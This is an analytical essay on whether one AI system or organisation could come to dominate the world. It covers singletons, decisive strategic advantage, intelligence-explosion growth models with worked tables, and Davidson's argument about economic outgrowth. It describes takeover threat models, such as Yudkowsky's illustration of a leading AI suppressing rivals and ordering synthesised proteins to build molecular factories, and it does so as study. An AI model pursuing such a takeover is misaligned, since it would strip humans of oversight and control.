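# Would a single AI system come to dominate the world? The formal, economic and historical arguments

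## What the claim says and what would support it

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how many advanced AI systems will shape the future. Some expect a unipolar outcome, in which a single system, or a single organisation in charge of one, gets so far ahead that it can determine the course of events alone. Others expect a multipolar outcome, in which many systems with different owners and aims keep competing and trading with one another. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines cleverer still, and much of the later debate starts from that idea. Most of the debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, particularly his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

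Whether one AI would come to dominate affects what people should prepare for. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts the possible routes to a world with one dominant AI or many, points out that if one AI ends up in control, getting its values right might be the only problem worth solving. In a world of many AIs, it may matter more to build institutions that keep cooperation worthwhile for both AIs and people. Neither outcome guarantees people a say, since many AIs could push humans aside as thoroughly as one could.

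### Four different claims

"One AI will dominate the world" can mean at least four things:

- Developers will only ever build one advanced AI.
- One AI will outstrip the rest and take control.
- One company's model will serve nearly everyone.
- Many AIs will combine into one.

The claim that there will only ever be one AI system is already false, because several developers have frontier models (the most capable general models of their date). *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a user-vote ranking for 16–22 November 2026 in which Google, Meta and Anthropic all had entries in the top five. The other three claims remain open, because a takeover, a monopoly or a merger could still happen later.

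Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. A company could sell AI to 95% of the world's users and still pay taxes, lose lawsuits and obey export controls. An AI could in principle seize control without ever having customers. A merger requires only a set of AIs that would each do better inside a union than outside it, so it could happen without a front-runner.

### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

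Bostrom's broadest term is "singleton", which he uses in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it would have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton need not be a machine. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that nobody else had the power to threaten or thwart. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to hold the same basic values, and the universal spread of a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another, so that holdouts eventually find it in their interest to join. A singleton can contain as much internal variety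 as a liberal democracy. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. That judgement covers every kind of singleton, not only a ruling AI. Part of his reason for it is that political units have grown over time from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, a trend that points to a world federation at least as much as to a ruling AI. A decisive lead in AI is only one of the routes he describes, so someone could accept his hypothesis and still think that no AI will ever run the world.

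The narrower term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The chapter asks whether any AI project will get such an advantage and, separately, whether the project will use it to form a singleton. Either the advantage or a singleton can exist without the other. A government might hold the advantage and decline to use it, so that no singleton forms. States might also form a singleton by treaty, without anyone ever having held the advantage.

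The size of the advantage needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, and that an AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would not have dominated anything. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines the advantage more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents, a standard few historical conquerors would have met. An argument that a leading AI would probably win a fight may therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not Takahashi's.

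*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, defines the opposite of a singleton as a world in which several AIs have different goals, each holds only part of the power, and none can destroy or control the others. These conditions must last for a significant time, but not for ever. Takahashi divides such worlds into two kinds, according to what prevents a singleton. In his "multipolar" scenario, a singleton remains technically possible, but treaties or other external factors prevent it. In his "ecosystem" scenario, AI performance reaches a limit before any system can gain a decisive advantage. The difference is important for forecasting because a shift in the balance of power, or an act of terrorism, could still turn the multipolar scenario into a singleton.

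### What counts as one AI

AIs are harder to count than people. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights can run copies on thousands of machines. In an earlier essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom observed that an extra copy of an AI costs almost nothing, so the number of artificial minds could quickly become very large. He allowed that it might instead be more efficient to put all the computing power into one giant mind.

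The number of AI systems depends on what we count. If a company runs its model as ten thousand copies, one for each business customer, there is one set of weights and one developer. But there may be ten thousand goals, since each copy works for a different firm, and those firms may be rivals. An army that buys models from three developers and runs them all under one command has three sets of weights but a single decision-maker.

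Grace makes the same point about takeover. The copies of one AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control them and they do not form what she calls a strategic unit. She adds that this is usual with new technologies. If a developer sells its AI to many organisations, modified for each one's purposes, that AI has in some sense taken over the world, but the agents making decisions act for much of society.

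Copies with the same goals might still act as one. *Paths to singleton* states as a premise that agents with the same utility function (a score for every possible outcome, which the agent tries to make as high as possible) will coordinate well enough to be treated as a single agent. That is reasonable if they all want the same state of the world, but much less so if the goal refers to whoever holds it. For example, two copies that each want to enlarge their own budget are rivals, even though they have identical weights and, in a sense, identical instructions.

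The speed of light also limits how fast an AI spread across many places can act as a unit, and so do two results in computer science. Takahashi cites a theorem that a system storing the same information in several places cannot guarantee consistent copies, constant availability and tolerance of broken connections all at once. Another result shows that a single failed process can prevent a distributed system from reaching agreement in finite time. Takahashi concedes that, in practice, waiting long enough for the failure to clear often solves both problems. These limits therefore slow a scattered AI but do not rule out its acting as a unit. They would matter a good deal in a fast-moving conflict but hardly at all in a decade-long economic expansion.

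The takeover claim concerns the number of coordinated decision-makers, and the market claim the number of developers. The merger claim is that the number of decision-makers falls to one, however many sets of weights remain.

### How to judge a formal argument

Much of the case on each side consists of models and numbered premises. Such an argument can fail because its conclusion does not follow or because a premise is false. It can also have no apparent flaw of either kind and still lack data to support the premise its conclusion most depends on.

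*The polarity problem* asks how likely a unipolar scenario is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking artificial general intelligence exists. A natural first answer compares how long the first such AI needs to gain overwhelming power with how long it takes a second one to appear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first needs six months. If the second arrives after two years, the first has eighteen months in which it could suppress any successor. If the second arrives after three months, it is already running when the first becomes strong enough to move against it, and may be able to defend itself.

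The inference is reasonable but incomplete. It also requires that the first AI would use its power to keep others down, and that no government or coalition would stop it before then. Grace reports that in Bostrom's historical examples the leading project was ahead by a few months to a few years. That range covers both of the invented cases, so we can't use it to decide between them. Nobody has measured how long an AI would need to take over the world.

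Sometimes the missing premise is harder to spot. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map hosted at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out the book's central reasoning about extinction. Its premises are that a superintelligence has the means to bring any resource on Earth under its control, that intelligence does not fix an agent's final goals, and that superintelligent systems with almost any goal will want as many resources as they can get. The conclusion is that a superintelligent system is likely to take control of everything. If two such systems appeared in the same month, each would have the motive and, taken alone, the means to do so, but they could not both end up with everything. The premises don't determine whether one would win, they would share, or they would fight to a standstill. The map isn't flawed for leaving this open, since it is about danger to humans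 and not the number of AIs. But an argument for a single winner needs a further premise about how far ahead the leader is.

*Paths to singleton* concludes that only the fastest feasible path to a singleton matters. This follows from its assumption that any singleton, once established, would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress every potential rival. Without that assumption, slower paths could matter too, because a later challenger could undo what an earlier one had achieved.

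### Three kinds of growth

Whether a small lead becomes a large one depends heavily on the shape of growth. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, where each step adds 100%. In superexponential growth the percentage rises, as in 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, where the steps add 100%, 200%, 300% and 400%. In slower-than-exponential growth the percentage falls, as in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, where the first step adds 100% and the last adds 25%.

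Now let a second project follow exactly the same path as the leader, one step behind.

| Kind of growth | Leader's series | Leader's size as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Superexponential | 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Slower than exponential | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 |

The delay is the same in every row. Under exponential growth, the leader stays twice as large as the follower. Under superexponential growth, its relative lead grows even though the follower makes no mistakes, and under slower-than-exponential growth, the follower nearly catches up. This arithmetic underlies Bostrom's remark, as summarised by Grace, that if progress is accelerating, a project that started just behind the leader might still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

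Hyperbolic growth, an extreme form of superexponential growth, would reach infinity at a finite date. If a quantity doubles in eight months, then in four, then in two, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within sixteen months. No physical quantity can grow that way, so anyone who fits such a curve to data has to say where the curve stops applying.

The table assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but ideas leak, staff change jobs and companies sell their products. Grace's summary lists this diffusion of ideas among the factors that set the size of the gap. It also lists others that the table leaves out, including regulation or expropriation of the winnings, how easy it is to stay ahead once far ahead, and whether AI can solve the loyalty problems of human organisations. The table's numbers also have no obvious unit. Being five times as capable at AI research might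 translate into overwhelming power or into a slightly better product.

### The positions

There are five positions in the field, which differ on how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress, how long leads last, whether a leader could turn its lead into control, and whether that control would last.

- The first AI able to improve itself will leave its rivals behind before they can respond.
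- One country or company will use AI to outgrow everyone else, so that the winner is a human institution; Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail*, for instance, expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons.
- AI is a winner-take-all market, in which one supplier ends up serving nearly everyone.
- Many AIs will merge into one by bargaining, for example by adopting a compromise between their goals and pursuing it jointly.
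- Many AIs will persist, because, in the version that AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases in order to dispute it, trade and theft spread the technology among many projects and coalitions form to counterbalance whoever is in front.

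## The view that the first self-improving AI leaves its rivals behind

The oldest argument for a single dominant AI begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If each improvement makes the next one quicker to find, the first project to start this process might gain an uncatchable lead before any other project starts.

### The intelligence explosion

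The idea comes from Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people had to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition of Good's that Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

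Good's argument compares a machine with its human makers. It has no premise about a second machine or about how much better each design would be than the last. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of intelligence, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as the argument requires, yet the total gain never exceeds 20 points. An explosion requires each gain to lead to another of similar size. The philosopher David Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and considered it the key issue.

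Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) turned Chalmers's issue into a question about returns on investment. An AI can use its abilities to get more computing power, run faster or find better algorithms, and all of these increase its abilities, which it can then use to improve itself again. Yudkowsky asks how large the increase is each time.

Yudkowsky uses a nuclear pile to illustrate why the answer matters, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. In a pile, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a factor of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The physicists could control it because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the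 neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on both the return and the delay before reinvestment.

He then describes three points on a spectrum of possible returns:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", the factor is below 1. Each further gain in ability costs exponentially more computing power, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one.
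- In an "intelligence combustion", the factor is just above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AIs gradually speed up growth, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of it. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
- In an "intelligence explosion", the factor is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, for example by rewriting its own code or by renting or stealing computers that already exist.

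Chip factories play little part in this scenario because the AI needs to reinvest its gains quickly. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the AI can keep reinvesting, the hourly investment compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the year. An AI that could either build chip factories or improve its own software would therefore start with the software.

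### Why the returns might be high

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. If every step up in intelligence took exponentially more effort or hardware, the later step should have taken much longer or human brains should be much larger.

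He then imagines "folding in" this curve, so that each improvement feeds back into the process that produced it. Natural selection put fairly steady pressure on brains to improve, and it did not become more effective as they did. An AI that designs its own successor would apply more pressure after each success. If steady pressure produced steady gains, growing pressure should produce accelerating ones. He expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck for lack of ability or to improve faster and faster, with only a narrow range in between.

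His evidence from computing is more mixed. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for a steady rise in their ratings, which favours the fizzle. But by his figures Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700, and better algorithms allowed the later program Deep Rybka 3 to reach 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. He also suspects that exponentially growing investment in science has produced a roughly constant amount of progress each year, though he blames this partly on how researchers organise themselves. He concludes that no single law covers all these cases.

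The evolutionary argument seems good against the claim that intelligence always needs exponentially growing inputs. It's much less informative about what happens above the human level, because nothing has evolved there. Yudkowsky replies that we know of no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just after that point, and that humans are poor designs, since most of us can't multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. If so, it would seem a coincidence for progress to stop soon after the human level. But his reply doesn't give a growth rate, and he says he lacks the data for quantitative predictions.

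### Why one project and not all of them

High returns to AI research could still advance all projects together. Yudkowsky asks why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead, and answers that knowledge spreads between countries. Early humans, by contrast, did pull away from chimpanzees, because the genes behind their better brains never entered the chimpanzee population. Whether the first self-improving AI leaves its rivals behind therefore depends on whether its improvements spread to them.

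In his "extremely local" scenario, the few leading projects keep most of their research secret, and their AIs differ so much in design that one can't easily use another's improvements. One project makes a basic algorithmic discovery that the others lack, and its AI can spread over more and more hardware while still pursuing coherent goals. Late in its development, the AI's capabilities jump. A seven-day lead then becomes a wide technological gap, and the AI uses it to shut down or restrict any competitor it chooses, which makes it a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

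In the "extremely global" scenario, AI designs are similar enough for their owners to trade improvements. An AI earns far more by selling an innovation to thousands of others than by keeping it to itself. Projects that fall behind can use cheap knowledge to catch up, and by the time one project is 90% of the way to an important technology, another is at least 88% of the way there.

Yudkowsky leans towards the local scenario, mainly because he expects the returns to be so large that the other conditions hardly matter. He gives an example, which he calls too extreme to be plausible, in which a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) within five seconds. The runner-up would be very unlikely to find the trick in those five seconds. The discoverer would also have no reason to sell it, since keeping it secret for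 five seconds would be worth more than anything a buyer could offer.

He also had a weaker reason, the variety of approaches to AI in 2013. That reason is much less convincing now, since the developers of today's frontier models all train large neural networks by broadly similar methods. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their authors shared algorithms, and this had already moved him "significantly" towards thinking that a world of many AIs was not completely unthinkable. He also accepted that the two outcomes might be close enough for policy to decide between them.

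Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* resembles the comparison in *The polarity problem*, but it compares a project's lead over its rivals with the length of the takeoff, the period from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the leader's inventions have years to leak. The argument doesn't need a particular theory of self-improvement, only a takeoff that is short compared with the lead. But it covers only which project reaches superintelligence first, and a further argument has to establish that the second project never does.

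### The growth equation

A simple equation makes it possible to check how far these arguments go. Let S be a project's capability, measured as a single number, and suppose that it grows according to

dS/dt = k × S^(1+e)

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and e describes how strongly existing capability helps produce more. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, which is k × S^e. Growth is therefore exponential when e is 0, faster than exponential when e is above 0 and slower than exponential when e is below 0.

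If a second project follows the same curve four months behind, it has the capability today that the leader had four months ago. The leader's advantage, as a ratio, is therefore always the factor by which the leader has grown over the last four months.

**When e = 0**, that factor never changes. If the leader is four months ahead and capability doubles every four months, the leader always has twice the follower's capability. With a doubling time of a year, the ratio would be only 1.26. With a doubling time of a week, capability would double about seventeen times in four months, and the leader would be about 170,000 times as capable. So a leader can get far ahead without superexponential growth if capability doubles many times within its lead.

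**When e is above 0**, the equation implies that the quantity S^(−e) falls by the same amount every month. It reaches zero at a definite date, which we can call t\*, and at that date S would be infinite. The solution is

S = [e × k × (t\* − t)]^(−1/e)

The follower's blow-up date is four months later, so the leader's advantage is (1 + 4/m)^(1/e), where m is the number of months until the leader's blow-up date. The table shows this advantage for three values of e.

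| Time before the leader's blow-up date | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.78 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 1 month | 25 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 1 week | about 340 | about 18 | 4.3 |

With e = 1, a lead that looks modest a year before the blow-up date is fivefold a month before it and about eighteenfold in the last week. The ratios are smaller for e = 2, even though capability feeds on itself more strongly, because with a larger e more of the growth comes at the very end and less of it has happened at any given time before the date.

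Yudkowsky gives an example in which human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, then start running on those computers themselves. The next doubling takes 9 months and the one after takes 4.5, so computer speed reaches infinity after 36 months in total. (If the researchers speed up continuously rather than only at each doubling, it takes about 26 months.) Computer speed then grows at a rate proportional to its square, which is the e = 1 case. Yudkowsky does not believe the numbers and uses the example only to suggest that research should go substantially faster once researchers can reinvest in their own speed.

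The size of today's gap is weak evidence of which case we're in, because a modest gap can still become a runaway lead. Suppose the leader is now growing fast enough to double its capability in four months. If growth has been exponential, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If e = 1, it is only 1.69 times as capable, because it was growing more slowly a few months ago. But in that case the ratio would pass 2 in less than two months and keep rising.

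**When e is below 0**, capability still grows without limit, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls towards 1. With e = −1, the leader adds the same amount every month. One year after it starts improving, it has 1.5 times the follower's capability, falling to 1.2 times after two years and 1.03 times after ten. The absolute gap can grow even while the ratio shrinks. With e = −0.5, and units that make a system's capability the square of the number of months since it started improving, the leader is ahead by 144 to 64 after one year and by 14,400 to 13,456 after ten, so the gap grows from 80 to 944 while the ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.07. The ratio might matter more in a war of attrition, whereas the absolute gap could decide who first reaches a fixed threshold, such as being able to break into the other's computers.

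### A window of four months

In all three cases, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's changes, but the lead in time stays at four months, even in the week when the leader is eighteen times as capable.

This matters because growth must eventually slow. Suppose that e = 1, that the leader's capability is 1 a year before its blow-up date, and that capability has a ceiling of 120. The leader reaches the ceiling about three days before the date. The follower's capability is then 2.9, so the ratio between them peaks at 41. The ratio then falls, because the follower keeps improving while the leader stays at the ceiling.

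| Months after the leader reaches the ceiling | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2.9 | 41 |
| 1 | 120 | 3.9 | 31 |
| 2 | 120 | 5.7 | 21 |
| 3 | 120 | 10.9 | 11 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 1 |

The leader has at least ten times the follower's capability for nearly three and a half months, and then loses its whole advantage. A ceiling ten times as high would raise the peak ratio to about 400, but the follower would still reach it four months after the leader.

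So the equation implies only a temporary lead. The argument for permanent dominance must also assume that the leader stops the follower before it catches up, such as by destroying its computers, buying up the chips it needs or getting a government to close it down. The equation doesn't include any such action, so someone could accept that e is well above 0 and still expect several equally capable AIs a few months after the first.

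Yudkowsky supplies the further premise, since his leading AI restricts its competitors while it is far ahead. Under the e = 1 curve, its seven-day lead would become a large ratio, about 8 one day before the blow-up date and 169 one hour before. But the AI would have only about seven days to act. In his illustration, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories, gets custom proteins back, and uses them to build molecular factories. He says some laboratories could deliver within 72 hours, so one order would take three of the seven days, and a second order to correct a mistake in the first would leave one day.

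He also treats predicting protein structures as a threshold beyond which this kind of technology comes within reach. AlphaFold, a system built by Google DeepMind, has since become very good at that task, and no molecular factories have followed. This is weak evidence against the scenario, because AlphaFold only predicts structures, and Yudkowsky had in mind a general AI that would go on to use the predictions. But it suggests that turning a solved scientific problem into the expected technology can take a lot of work, all of which an AI would have to do inside the window.

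The equation also assumes that both projects follow the same curve, which favours whoever is ahead. Suppose the leader is twice as capable as the follower and doubles its capability every four months. If the follower has better researchers or more computers and doubles every three and a half months, it catches up after 28 months. Yudkowsky similarly writes in a footnote that an AI that would take centuries to reach superintelligence is irrelevant, because some other project will start later and get there first. The first AI to improve itself and the first to become superintelligent could therefore be different systems.

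### When rivals compete for the same resources

In the arguments so far, each project grows on its own and neither can slow the other down. A stronger claim is that competition itself produces a single winner. Nathan Langley, a physics undergraduate at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro who works independently, makes this claim in *Singleton Attractors*, a preprint (a paper circulated before peer review). On his website, he calls one dominant intelligence "the inevitable long-run outcome" wherever self-improving systems compete.

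A simple model shows when competition for resources would let the leading AI leave its rivals behind. One exponent, beta, measures how quickly the returns to self-improvement diminish as a system becomes more capable. Another, alpha, measures how strongly a system's share of the contested resources, such as chips, electricity or money, responds to its capability. With two systems, if alpha is greater than beta, the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's grows without limit. In the plain growth equation, diminishing returns would instead push that ratio towards 1.

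To see why, let the two systems, with capabilities A and B, divide a fixed pool of resources in proportion to A^alpha and B^alpha. Let each one's capability grow at a speed equal to its share of the pool times its own capability to the power 1 − beta. If we divide A's percentage growth rate by B's, the size of the pool cancels and we are left with

(A/B)^(alpha − beta)

When A is ahead and alpha is above beta, this number is greater than 1, so the leader grows by a higher percentage than the follower and the ratio between them increases. If alpha is below beta, the number is less than 1 and the ratio shrinks. Competition for resources therefore doesn't by itself guarantee a single winner.

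In the next table, the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, with beta at 0.5 in both cases. The table shows the follower's capability, and the ratio between the two systems' capabilities, when the leader reaches various levels.

| Leader | Follower if alpha = 1 | Ratio | Follower if alpha = 0.25 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 10.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 15 | 78 | 1.3 |
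| 10,000 | 10.9 | about 920 | about 9,260 | 1.08 |

With alpha = 1, the follower's capability never exceeds about 11.7, because the leader takes nearly all of the resources. The lead in time, which stayed at four months in the plain equation, now grows without limit, because the follower never reaches levels that the leader has already passed. A ceiling on capability would no longer guarantee that the follower catches up. If the ceiling were 10,000, the leader could reach it while the follower was still at 10.9, and whether the follower then caught up would depend on whether the leader kept its share of the resources.

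This is a better basis for lasting dominance than rapid growth alone, but the premise already contains most of the conclusion. Assuming that alpha is above beta means assuming that being ahead brings in extra resources faster than being advanced slows a system down. That is a form of increasing returns, in which being further ahead makes further gains easier, and people who expect many AIs dispute it. Reducing the question to a comparison of two exponents is still useful, because we can ask what would change them. Alpha falls if an investor backs the runner-up as a hedge or a government reserves chips for smaller developers, and it rises if the leader can buy up the whole supply of chips.

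The model also assumes that the pool is fixed. If each developer can build its own power stations and order its own chips without leaving less for the others, the shares drop out and the model reduces to the plain equation. In practice, developers probably compete hard for some inputs, such as the next year's output of advanced chips, and much less for others, such as published ideas, so a single value of alpha is unlikely to describe both.

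The result also holds for more than two systems if every system's share follows the same rule, because the pool then cancels when we compare any two of them. If customers who leave the third-largest developer mostly go to the second-largest, or if several trailing developers combine their computers, the rule fails and the leader's advantage over its nearest rival may shrink.

The model also leaves out luck, which matters most while the race is close. If the leader starts only 10% ahead in the earlier case with alpha = 1, then when it reaches 100 times the follower's starting level, the follower is at about 47 times that level, so the ratio is still only a little over 2. A failed training run, a lawsuit or a lucky discovery could easily reverse the order during that period, and under the same equations the other system would then pull ahead.

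## The view that one country or company outgrows everyone else

A leader might not have to shut down its rivals if its economy grew so much faster that they stopped mattering. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output. If so, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

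### Why growth might keep speeding up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Relative sizes stay the same when everyone grows at the same exponential rate, so the view that one country or company will outgrow the rest depends on growth accelerating.

Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that automates physical labour as well as mental work, could make economic growth accelerate. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With the same number of workers, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because eventually everyone has as many machines as they can run. AGI would let the country spend its output on extra labour too. Doubling both machines and AI workers could about double output, which the country could reinvest in more of both.

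That gives rapid growth, but not necessarily accelerating growth. The percentage growth rate keeps rising if some of the extra output funds research that makes every machine and AI worker more productive. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of near-complete automation and conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate, and that automating research would speed up the change.

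Davidson set out the historical case for acceleration in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). On the figures he used, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He attributes this to a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people had fewer children as output rose, which broke the loop. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown by about 2% a year. AI workers could restore the loop, since a country could build more of them whenever it had more to spend.

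Estimates of world output in 5000 BCE are rough, while the 2% trend is based on much better data. Davidson also reported a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. In the 2025 essay, he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

### A leader with 60% of world output

To show what acceleration would do to countries' shares, Davidson uses a hyperbolic equation:

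Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace of growth. This is the e = 1 case of the earlier growth equation, in which an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. 1/Y falls by k every year, whatever the size of the economy, so the difference between two economies' values of 1/Y never changes.

Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, produces 40. The difference between 1/40 and 1/60 is 1/120. As the leader's output grows towards infinity, its 1/Y approaches zero, so the bloc's 1/Y approaches 1/120. The bloc's output can therefore never pass 120, three times its starting level. The table assumes that the leader initially grows at 3% a year, so the bloc initially grows at 2%.

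| Years | Leader's output | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 16.7 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 25 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 31.3 | 960 | 107 | 90% |
| 33.2 | 11,760 | 119 | 99% |

The leader reaches 90% of world output after growing 16-fold, and 99% after growing 196-fold. Nobody else becomes poorer, and the rest of the world almost trebles its output. The leader's share takes 25 years to rise from 60% to 75%, then about eight more to reach 99%. At the end, the leader's output would double again within about a month, so its factories, mines and power stations would have to double that quickly too. Davidson thinks doubling times of a few weeks are plausible at the limits of technology.

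He also gives a calculation that assumes much less extreme growth. At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, an economy 50% larger than its rival, as in a 60/40 split, is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. If growth sped up until output doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times as large as its rival. The leader's share could therefore pass 99% without monthly doublings, provided that the faster growth lasted long enough and the rival didn't shorten the 14-year gap by copying.

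### Trade

The United States produces about 25% of the world's output, not 60%. Davidson argues that if all the other countries traded with one another, they would grow as a single economy with the remaining 75%. The difference between 1/25 and 1/75 is 1/37.5, so American output could rise to at most 37.5% of today's world output, or 1.5 times its current level, while the bloc's output grew without limit. When the bloc's output had quadrupled, the American share would have fallen from 25% to 10%.

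The United States could try to bargain for a larger share by offering to trade with the bloc. Davidson doubts this would work, because a country whose share shrinks towards zero without a deal has a weak bargaining position. He adds that a century of trade hasn't given the United States most of the world's output. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else this way.

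Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give one country more than half of world output. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share rose from about 1% to 8%. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined, and if it rose eightfold relative to theirs, the United States would have about 72% of the total. The same rise would give China about two-thirds. Britain's example shows that a new technology can change shares greatly, but its rise took 400 years, and at the end it was still selling to the other 92% of the world economy and was far below the 50% that Davidson's argument requires.

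Allies could also pool their economies. By Davidson's figures, the United States has about 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, the United Kingdom 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Together they have 50.5%, so the bloc would start with less than half if even Australia, the smallest of them, stayed out.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. A United States that stopped trading would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden break would be costly, and imagines that it might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half afterwards, and could then outgrow the others. If its output doubled every year, or even every week, it would soon make up the loss. The leader might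 not even need to stop trading, since the threat would give the others good reason to accept a trade deal that left it on course to dominate. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

This reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the others' fell only from 40 to 20, the leader would have no advantage when the race began. A leader that relies on foreign chip equipment, minerals or factories could easily lose the larger proportion.

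### Copying the leader's technology

Davidson takes diffusion much more seriously. Countries behind the technological frontier can copy discoveries that took the leader hard work, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. This already happens in AI. The Chinese developer of DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training techniques, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the output of an AI they rent, or take apart a chip or a robot to learn how it works.

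Trade would spread the technology even without theft. AI labour is more useful with workers, factories and raw materials to direct, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AIs telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. If several American companies competed for this business, the German firms might keep much of the profit. The first advanced robots would be in Germany, where they would build the next generation.

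The American government could forbid such sales, but it would give up income. When an American firm sells a new technology abroad, both firms gain, and so does the buyer's country, which learns how to make something similar. The sale makes the United States richer while reducing its share of future world output. A government trying to make its citizens as rich as possible would therefore allow many sales that it would block if its goal were to outgrow the rest of the world.

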